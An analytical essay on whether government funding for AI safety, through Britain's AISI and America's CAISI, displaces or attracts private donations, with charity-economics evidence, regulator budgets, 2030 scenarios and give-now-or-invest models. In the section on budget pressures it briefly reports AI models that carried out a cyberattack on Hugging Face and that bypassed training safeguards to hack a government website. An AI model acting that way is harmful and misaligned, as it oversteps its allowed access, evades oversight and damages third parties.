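Andreoni and Payne conclude that if charities are fundraising less because they receive grants, a government can require them to raise some private money as a condition of the grant. It could do little if donors were withdrawing of their own accord. The Carnegie library grants used a similar condition, but there the private donor required governments to contribute. Such a condition would suit AI safety less well, because many groups would have to raise the money from Coefficient, which would then have less for others.

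### How foundations react

Most of this evidence comes from charities with many small donors. Andreoni and Payne (2013) provide a better comparison for AI safety because they used Canadian tax filings, which show how much of a charity's money comes from foundations and other charities. They studied more than 13,000 social welfare and community charities for up to 15 years. A dollar of government grants reduced private funding by 83 to 98 cents in total, again mostly because charities did less fundraising.

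Individuals who gave directly would have increased their gifts after a government grant if the charity had kept up its fundraising. Foundations and other charities gave roughly 30 cents less for each dollar of government money, which was about a third of the total fall in private funding.

Andreoni and Payne attribute the difference to what each type of donor knows. An individual may take a grant as a sign that the charity is well run. A foundation has probably read the charity's accounts, so it learns little from the grant except that its own money is now less important. AI safety's main funders are much more like the foundations. The estimate for foundations is less certain than the total, though, because the filings don't show how much each charity spent to attract each type of donor. Andreoni and Payne had to assume that charities divided their fundraising budgets efficiently, so that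 the last dollar spent on each type of donor raised the same amount.

These results also may not apply to a whole field, because they measure what happens to individual charities. A foundation that takes money from one charity can give it to another with the same purpose. Suppose a foundation gives two shelters $500,000 each. One wins a government grant, and the foundation moves $300,000 to the other. Private giving to the first shelter has been crowded out, but total giving to shelters is unchanged. Coefficient can similarly move money from a group that AISI supports to another safety group. As long as donors have other safety work they want to fund, estimates from individual charities therefore overstate how much public grants reduce total giving to AI safety.

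### Grants as a sign of quality

Government grants could also increase donations by giving donors evidence that the recipient is a good charity. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2012) tested this with American tax returns. Heutel expected the effect to be largest for young charities, because donors know least about them. He found that grants did increase donations, and that the effect was larger for younger charities.

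This conflicts with Andreoni and Payne's result, although both studies used American tax returns. The results evidently depend heavily on which charities are studied and how bias is corrected. The British lottery programme allows a less biased comparison because it comes closer to awarding grants at random.

Britain's National Lottery gives 28% of its revenue to charities. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2013) studied applications for its larger grants, above £60,000. A panel scored each application and then met to choose the winners. Sometimes a charity won while another with the same or a slightly better score lost. The researchers treated such decisions as close to chance and compared the incomes of winners and losers before and after them.

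*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) uses data on more than 5,000 grant applications from 2002 to 2005. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, so it did not fully crowd out other money. For charities with incomes below £1m, a grant seems to have attracted additional money, and the benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award. Smaller charities that won also survived longer.

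However, comparing winners with losers can exaggerate crowding in. If a donor moves £10,000 from a charity that lost to one that won, the gap between their donations widens by £20,000, but total giving stays the same. The applicants also mostly wanted money for new activities that extended their existing work, and other funders may be more willing to add money for new activities than to replace money for old ones.

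In AI safety, Coefficient would learn little from an AISI grant that its own staff could not find out. New donors might learn more, such as Anthropic employees who are choosing between groups they don't know well. A donor without technical staff could use AISI's list of Alignment Project grants as free advice. Such donors might then give more in total, or they might just switch their donations to the groups on the list.

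A public grant can also help with projects that are useless until most of the cost is covered. Andreoni notes that charities planning a new building usually secure about 30% of the cost from a few large donors before announcing the campaign. Otherwise each donor may hold back, fearing that the building will never go up. A government grant can provide the same reassurance. A safety group that needed £10m for a computing cluster might find it much easier to raise the last £7m after a government had promised the first £3m. But the benefit is small when one foundation could pay for the whole cluster.

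Large donors also have to consider whether their gifts will reduce public spending. Heutel mentions a worry that large grants from the Gates Foundation and others led governments to cut health budgets. His study of American charities found no evidence that private donations affected government grants, but de Wit and colleagues cite research on American higher education in which private gifts did lead governments to spend less. One small donation will not alter AISI's budget, but a Coefficient grant as large as the £120m increase conceivably could reduce it if ministers thought the grant paid for the same work.

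### What happens in research

Research funding is a closer match to AI safety than shelters or radio stations are, and studies of it tend to find less crowding out. In a 2001 study of American research universities, Payne estimated that each extra dollar of federal research funding brought in about 65 cents of private donations. A federal grant is a respected sign of quality in science, and a university has a permanent fundraising office that keeps raising money after one professor wins a grant. Safety groups have much smaller fundraising operations, so they might well stop fundraising once they had enough money.

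International comparisons support the same conclusion, though they are weaker evidence. De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues (2018) compared 19 countries in *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?* and found no link between what governments spent on a field and how much donors gave to it. ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, notes that most earlier work covered a single country or relied on national totals.

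The 19-country study also found that in countries where governments spent more on core welfare services, donors shifted their giving towards other fields such as the environment, foreign aid and the arts. De Wit's thesis lists education and research among the fields with the strongest evidence that public spending and donations rise together. But this may be because governments and donors both give more to research in countries that value it.

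The best-known British figure for medical research comes from Sussex and colleagues (2016), who followed spending in ten disease areas over 30 years. They estimated that each extra £1 of public research spending led to roughly another £1 of private research spending. The private spending was by pharmaceutical companies, while the public figure combined money from government and medical charities. The study therefore shows that research funded by government and charities attracts spending from companies, which can turn it into drugs. It cannot show whether government money attracts or displaces donations, because it counts the two together. For AI safety, the corresponding question would be whether public research leads AI companies to spend more on safety.

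Goolsbee argued that public research money can also raise researchers' pay. He estimated that this effect leads conventional studies to overstate by 30% to 50% how much research government spending buys. If the same were true of AI safety, a budget that seemed to pay for 100 more researchers would add only 67 to 77. The largest pay rises in his data went to groups such as physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depended heavily on defence spending. AI safety depends much less on public money, so the shortfall would probably be smaller.

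Cuts provide another test, because donors who withdraw when governments spend should return when that spending stops. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled large numbers of federal research grants, and some foundations responded quickly. The Spencer Foundation and three others offered bridge grants of up to $25,000 to education researchers who had lost National Science Foundation money. These could keep a doctoral student or assistant in work for a few months but could not replace a multi-year grant.

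Foundations could not have replaced the money even if they had wanted to. Graff Zivin's estimates imply that the federal government spends about $80bn to $107bn a year on basic science. To make up for a 10% cut, philanthropies would have to increase their $16bn by half to two-thirds. De Wit likewise concluded from the Dutch evidence that private giving can never fully compensate for lost public money. This limit does not currently apply to AI safety. Coefficient alone could replace CAISI's $10m budget with about 1% of what it expects to commit this year.

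### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety has few donors, and most of the money comes from organisations that compare causes deliberately, which should increase crowding out. De Wit and colleagues argue that experiments find more crowding out partly because each participant is one of a few donors and can see what the government has contributed. Coefficient is in a similar position. The 30 cents that Canadian foundations and other charities withdrew is probably a better starting point for AI safety than the average of about zero for donors in general.

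The tax that pays for public spending should affect AI safety donations less than it affects donations in experiments, because participants in experiments pay the tax, whereas most AI safety donors don't pay for AISI. De Wit and colleagues note that foundations are exempt from tax in many countries and make their grants independently of public subsidies. A tax-exempt foundation has reason to cut back only if public spending has reduced the need for its money. In the displacement models, though, a donor who gives mainly to other causes responds in much the same way whether or not they pay the tax.

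Crowding out should be weaker among the AI safety groups that donors support, because they do little mass fundraising and have no direct-mail campaigns or charity galas to cancel. Some will remain, because a research director who has just won an AISI grant may not bother to write another application. But groups that cap Good Ventures' share of their budget may ask it for more after a public grant, since a larger budget raises the amount they can accept.

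Coefficient and Longview, which help direct donors' money to charities, also persuade wealthy people to give to AI safety, often by arguing that it is neglected. If governments spent enough to weaken that argument, these organisations might recruit fewer new donors or promote other causes to existing ones. The charity studies would not detect this effect because they cover only the final recipients.

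Most public money for AI safety stays inside government. This should reduce crowding out more than any other feature of the funding, because donors have no reason to stop supporting work the government has not taken over. It also limits crowding in, because an institute that spends its budget on its own staff is not endorsing other organizations by funding them.

Some of these features suggest more crowding out and others suggest less, but they can be combined into a rough range. The table shows the assumptions per dollar of public spending, at today's mix of grants and in-house work.

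| Assumption | Low crowding out | High crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of public money that pays for work donors would otherwise fund | 10% | 50% |
| Fall in donations for each dollar of that money | 30 cents | 88 cents |
| Crowding out per public dollar | 3 cents | 44 cents |
| Donations that public grants bring in, per public dollar | 8 cents | None |
| Net effect on donations, per public dollar | +5 cents | −44 cents |

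The lower share applies if donors see little besides AISI's outside grants, which made up about 8% of its early funding, as a substitute for their own. The higher share applies if they also see nearly half of the in-house work as a substitute, which seems high given how much of that work relies on secret information or early access to models.

The lower figure for the fall in donations comes from the Canadian foundations. The higher figure is the model's prediction for a donor that spends 12% of its budget on AI safety and does not enjoy giving for its own sake. The experimental average of 64 cents lies between them, as one would expect if ordinary people care partly about the act of giving. Andreoni and Payne's 76 cents does too, but it is less relevant because most of it comes from reduced fundraising.

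The 8 cents of crowding in is an upper limit. It assumes that grants are 8% of public spending and that every recipient caps Good Ventures' share at half its budget, so each public dollar a recipient gets lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. Many recipients are university researchers who have no such cap.

Each dollar of government funding therefore probably changes private donations to AI safety by anywhere from a 5-cent increase to a 45-cent decrease. On the narrow count, the British and American governments spent at most about $125m in 2025. Spending that much would have changed donations by anywhere from an increase of about $6m to a decrease of about $56m. Even a $56m decrease would be too small to see in the estimates of private giving.

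The range applies only while governments do most of the work themselves. Under the same assumptions, a dollar given to an outside group could raise donations by as much as a dollar or reduce them by as much as 88 cents. A government that doubled its grants could affect donors more than one that doubled its testing staff, but the evidence from other causes can't show whether donations would rise or fall.

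## How large public funding may become and when donors should give

Much larger public budgets could displace far more donations than current ones do, so donors have reason to plan for them. A donor who expects a big public programme by 2030 may want to give now, when money is still scarce, while one who expects public funding to stall could invest the money and give more later.

### How large safety regulators are

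Regulators in older industries suggest how far public funding could grow. The budgets below are approximate figures for 2024.

| Regulator | Yearly budget | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $0.9bn | Industry fees, more than 80% |
| Safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | $1.7bn | Taxes on air tickets, cargo and fuel |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | $7bn | Taxpayers, with nearly half from industry fees |
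| European Medicines Agency | €0.5bn | Industry fees, about 90% |

The NRC costs about ten times as much as AISI did in 2025-26 and 90 times as much as CAISI. But it licenses and inspects more than 90 power reactors, while AISI and CAISI test models from a handful of companies and cannot stop a release. An AI regulator with similar powers might need less money than the NRC because it would have far fewer sites to inspect.

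Accidents have usually raised safety regulators' budgets slowly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget grew by roughly a third in the two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, but inflation accounted for most of the increase. The budget hardly changed after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. By 2024, the budget of the Federal Aviation Administration's safety office had risen by about 30%, but by less than 10% after inflation.

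Congress can move much faster when it creates a new body. It set up the Transportation Security Administration within ten weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks, and the agency hired more than 50,000 people in about a year. But those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and the agency needed staff at every airport.

Industry fees have tended to come long after an accident or scandal. In 1990, 11 years after Three Mile Island, Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all its costs from industry. Drug companies began paying the FDA for reviews in 1992, three decades after the thalidomide scandal led Congress to tighten the rules. They accepted the fees because they wanted faster decisions. Those fees have since grown from about $36m to more than $1bn a year.

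AI developers could afford similar fees. A 1% charge on the $12bn of operating expenses that CNA reported for Anthropic would raise $120m, 12 times CAISI's appropriation. If developers needed approval before a release, they might welcome a fee that shortened the wait. But a regulator that depended on three or four companies for funding could find it hard to offend one of them. Fees also tend to pay for reviews of particular products, so they would replace few donations to alignment research or independent criticism.

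### What economists think would be worth spending

Some economists think society should spend far more on AI safety than any of these regulators costs. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value American agencies place on preventing one death, roughly $10m. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by cutting back economic activity.

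His formula for the best share of GDP to spend, *s*, is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Using values he considers cautious (*δ* = 1%, *V* = 180 and *η* = 0.01), Jones gets 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's full model gives higher figures. It assumes that the risk comes once, after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of them, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. All of these results leave out the value of future generations.

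The percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, ten years of spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10m per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The model seems to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. Counting ten years in both would reduce the 1.8% estimate to about 0.18% of GDP, or roughly $50bn a year for the United States. In the main case, the same correction would justify no spending, because spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and reduce risk by an amount worth about $25,000 per person.

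The case for spending more than today can be made without the full model. Valuing 340 million American lives at $10m each gives $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $10bn a year for ten years would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of everyone in the country dying by 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 34,000. For $100m a year over the same period, the most that lawmakers have proposed for CAISI, the required reduction is 1 in 3.4 million. Nobody can measure such small changes, but a person who believes the risk is 1% could easily think that $100m a year would reduce it by that much.

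Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the danger completely, even if the risk is only about 1%, which they describe as the very bottom of the range among AI experts. No government can buy complete safety, so this figure is a poor guide to how much funding a testing institute should get.

Willingness to pay also doesn't automatically lead to a budget. Legislators disagree about the risk and have little evidence of how far another $1bn would reduce it. Countries can free-ride on each other's research. Legislators usually negotiate changes to last year's budget rather than start from the value of the lives at stake. Agencies mostly use the $10m figure to judge rules whose costs fall on companies. So if governments took AI risk as seriously as Jones recommends, much of the spending could come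 from AI companies complying with stricter rules.

### What pushes budgets up and what holds them down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. According to FedScoop, Obernolte told a House hearing the same week that the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission and that the centre would need close to $100m a year. He had already proposed $100m in June, so the attack strengthened his argument but did not change the sum. By early December Congress had not provided any of it.

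Britain acted faster. In September it emerged that another OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, and a month later the government announced the extra £120m for AISI. The Straits Times linked the announcement to growing concern about such incidents, although techUK had also lobbied for the increase. The £40m National Agentic Security Unit is easier to attribute to such incidents, because its job is to deal with AI agents that go rogue.

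Money that follows a cyberattack often goes to cyber defence, which counts as AI safety only on a wide definition. Britain gave £130m to the National Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, more than it gave AISI. In the United States, Senate appropriators have recommended about $2.68bn for the cyber security agency CISA in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is nearly 180 times the most the House committee would give CAISI. Further attacks could greatly raise public spending without replacing much of what donors fund.

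Public concern is also strong. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. Neither result shows that voters want to pay for a larger testing centre, and people who worry about data centres may be thinking of their electricity bills rather than AI safety.

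A law requiring testing would probably increase budgets more than public opinion would. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November that would make developers submit powerful models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days to review each model and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Congress would have to pay for enough reviewers, or models could be released before their reviews were finished. Most of this work would require security clearances, so government funding for it would replace few private donations.

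President Trump's policy makes such a law unlikely for now. His June 2 order on voluntary testing explicitly rules out using the scheme for mandatory licensing. A voluntary scheme needs fewer government staff, and it weakens the case for a bigger budget because a testing centre can examine only what companies agree to show it.

Democrats will control the new Congress by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a veto. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours and wants much stronger regulation, thinks funding for CAISSI is more likely to become law as part of a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as one that keeps the government open.

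*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that before the new Congress meets on January 3, Republicans hope to pass a bill giving the centre $100m a year from 2027 to 2029. The sum and the years match the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would authorize the money but not appropriate it.

Both countries can afford to spend more. An extra $90m for CAISI is about 0.1% of the $81bn in the Senate's spending bill for commerce, justice and science. But appropriators must keep the whole bill under a ceiling, so the money would have to come from other agencies, and the House already wants to cut NIST by 30%.

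Elections could also change the plans before 2030. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, seven months before AISI's current plan ends. The next American president will take office in January 2029, in time to shape the budget for fiscal 2030.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios cover only AISI and CAISI, which together get about $90m this year. AISI's budgets are for 2029-30 and CAISI's are for fiscal 2030. The scenarios use CNA's exchange rate.

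| Scenario | AISI | CAISI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | £60m | $10m | $90m |
| Steady growth | £100m | $100m | $230m |
| New regulators | £200m | $900m | $1.2bn |

In the Stall scenario, AISI spends its extra £120m early and returns to its old plan, while Congress passes one stopgap funding bill after another. Inflation would make both budgets worth less than they are now.

The Steady growth scenario requires Britain to spread the new money evenly over three years and Congress to appropriate all of the $100m that Obernolte wants. The British part is already mostly in place, but $100m is ten times the present US appropriation, so the outcome could easily fall between this scenario and Stall.

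In the New regulators scenario, the United States and Britain make testing compulsory, and companies pay much of the cost. The American body becomes about as large as the NRC, and Britain more than triples AISI's planned budget. The scenario probably requires an incident that kills people or disrupts services that millions use. Older regulators did not grow this fast, but AI incidents have become more frequent and CAISI starts from almost nothing. The scenario has perhaps a one in four chance of happening by 2030.

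### Giving now or investing

A donor can compare giving today with investing the money and giving it later. Let *P* be private funding for AI safety in a year, *G* public funding and *q* the substitution rate. Effective funding, which is the amount that competes with a new donation, is

*F* = *P* + *qG*.

With logarithmic returns, the good done by a small gift is proportional to 1/*F*. If the donor invests one unit for *T* years at a return of *r*, it grows to (1 + *r*)^*T*, but each unit then does good in proportion to 1/*F* at the later date. Giving now is therefore better if

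*F*(later) / *F*(now) > (1 + *r*)^*T*.

In other words, the donor should give now if effective funding will grow faster than her investments. Dividing the left side by the right gives how many times as much good a gift does now as it would later.

Suppose private funding stays at 250 while public funding rises from 150 to 1,000 in four years, and investments return 7% a year. The donor's money grows by a factor of 1.07^4, or 1.31.

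| Substitution rate | Effective funding now | Effective funding in four years | Value of giving now relative to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,250 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 450 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 0.76 |

In this example, giving now is better than waiting if the substitution rate is above about 0.1. Public funding grows so much that even a fairly weak overlap between public and private work is enough to favor giving now.

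Private funding for AI safety is currently far larger than public funding. In the next table, we assume that donors keep giving $1.2bn a year and that public funding moves from $90m to the level in each scenario over four years.

| Scenario | Substitution rate 0.1 | Substitution rate 0.5 | Substitution rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Steady growth | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
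| New regulators | 0.83 | 1.10 | 1.42 |

Public funding is a reason to give now only in the New regulators scenario, and only if the substitution rate is above about 0.35. The rate might never get that high if a regulator spent most of its budget on secret or compulsory reviews.

Private money could matter much more than public money. If donors doubled their giving to $2.4bn over the four years, a gift now would do about 1.5 times as much good as a later one, even if public money did not substitute for private money at all. This effect is larger than that of a new regulator at any substitution rate in the table. Donors deciding when to give should therefore pay at least as much attention to the plans of Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation as to Congress.

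The formula applies only to small donors. Coefficient supplies more than half of private funding, so its decision changes *F*. If it gave everything this year, the last grants would do much less good than the first, and little private funding would be left for later years. It therefore has reason to spread its spending over several years, whatever governments do.

### Urgency, learning and returns

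A donation made in 2030 may come too late. Suppose there is a chance *h* each year that the opportunity to reduce the risk disappears, because a catastrophe has happened or the important decisions have been made. The expected value of waiting *T* years is then multiplied by (1 − *h*)^*T*. With 7% returns and constant effective funding, giving now is better once *h* exceeds about 6.5% a year. If *h* is 10%, a gift now does about 1.16 times as much good as waiting, compared with 0.76 times if *h* is zero.

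Many AI safety donors would put the chance higher. Wiblin writes that companies may be able to fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. A donor who expected this to settle the outcome would have little reason to save for 2030. One who thinks dangerous AI is decades away could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

Waiting can also improve a donor's choices. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) discusses the economist Philip Trammell's argument that donors can invest their money, let it grow, and use what people learn in the meantime. If four more years of research showed a donor which half of today's projects were useless, and the others were equally good, she could double the good done by each dollar. But somebody has to fund that research, and if every donor waits for better evidence, it will take longer to arrive.

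The two effects are hard to combine. Even *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for investing, says that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Logarithmic returns are a convenient assumption, so a result close to 1 is not a reason for a donor to choose either option.

Recipients can sometimes invest the money themselves. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10bn to poor people, who put it in an index fund and earn the same 7% a year the donor could have earned. A safety group could also keep part of a grant in reserve, and it may know better than the donor when to spend it. But the donor gives up control of the money and can't move it if the group deteriorates.

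The right value of *r* depends on what the donor owns. If an Anthropic employee's shares doubled in four years, effective funding would also have to double before an early gift was better. With this return, in the example that starts from private funding of 250 and at a substitution rate of 0.2, giving now would do 0.8 times as much good as waiting, instead of 1.2 times. But the shares could also fall. They are most likely to rise sharply if AI advances quickly, and money given late would then have the least time to do good.

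### Donors who wait for each other

The calculations so far treat other people's funding as fixed, but funders react to each other. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) points out that a donor must consider how the timing of her gifts affects when others give. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models private funders who support the same public good but differ in patience, meaning how much they value future benefits compared with present ones. In the model's simplest cases, the more patient funders spend nothing at first and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

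A simplified example shows why. Two donors, one patient and one impatient, each have £100m to spend over two periods. Their money earns no interest, and returns to spending are logarithmic. The patient donor values both periods equally and wants the combined £200m split evenly. The impatient donor values the second period half as much as the first, so she wants about £133m spent in the first and £67m in the second.

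| What the patient donor does | What the impatient donor does | Total, first period | Total, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends £50m in each period | Spends £83m first, then £17m | £133m | £67m |
| Saves everything for the second period | Spends £100m first | £100m | £100m |

If the patient donor ignores the other donor and spends evenly, the impatient donor adjusts and gets exactly the division she wants. By saving everything, the patient donor gets the even division instead, and neither donor can then do better by changing plans alone.

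Trammell also finds that less patient funders have a first-mover advantage, because they can spend early knowing that patient funders, who still care about the future, will have to pay for it. On her own, the impatient donor in the example would keep £33m for the second period, but she spends that money in the first because the other donor will cover the second.

AI safety donors who expect governments to spend more later are in a similar position, since they can spend now and leave later work to public budgets. But governments differ from patient funders in Trammell's sense because they don't hold savings for AI safety, and whether they spend depends on elections and incidents. A donor who spends everything expecting a large government programme may find that it never arrives. Ministers might even delay it if donations made the problem look less urgent.

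The model also assumes that the funders differ only in patience. AI safety donors may differ more in when they expect dangerous AI to arrive. A donor who expects it in 2028 could give at a very different time from one who expects it in 2045, even if both are equally patient.

### What each view recommends

Suppose a donor has $1m for AI safety. If she expects public money to displace donations, she should give most of it soon, to work that governments are likely to take over. Model testing and alignment research are the best candidates, because a later public programme would most reduce the value of her gift in those areas. Once the programme arrived, she could move to a cause that governments still neglect. This strategy depends on the public money coming. In the Stall scenario, she would have done better to invest her money, unless she also thought the danger was close.

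A donor who thinks public money makes donations worth more can't use the formula as it stands, because it assumes that public money either lowers the value of a gift or leaves it unchanged. Such a donor could do more good by waiting. In the earlier example, a new test is worth £100,000 for each model it is used on, so if AISI tested 30 models this year and 90 a year by 2030, the test would do three times as much good in 2030 as it would this year. But staff take years to train, and a government may need a test ready on the day a model appears. The donor should therefore pay for training and development now and save some money for joint programmes later.

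A donor might also keep a reserve for the weeks after a serious incident. Wiblin expects that politicians' willingness to act could become 10 or 100 times greater, and urges people to draft legislation now, while they have time to get it right. Funding this work costs little compared with the budgets it could affect. Donors would have to respect the limits on lobbying and guess which kind of incident to prepare for.

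Someone who thinks donors will always be needed would concentrate on work that governments cannot or will not fund, such as advocacy and independent criticism of public bodies. The substitution rate there is close to zero, so she can largely ignore public budgets when deciding when to give. Her decision depends on urgency, investment returns, what other private donors will do and whether the groups can plan ahead. If her $1m earned 7% a year, she could promise a watchdog about $244,000 a year for five years, starting a year from now, and the group could hire permanent staff without waiting for a government or another donor to renew a grant.
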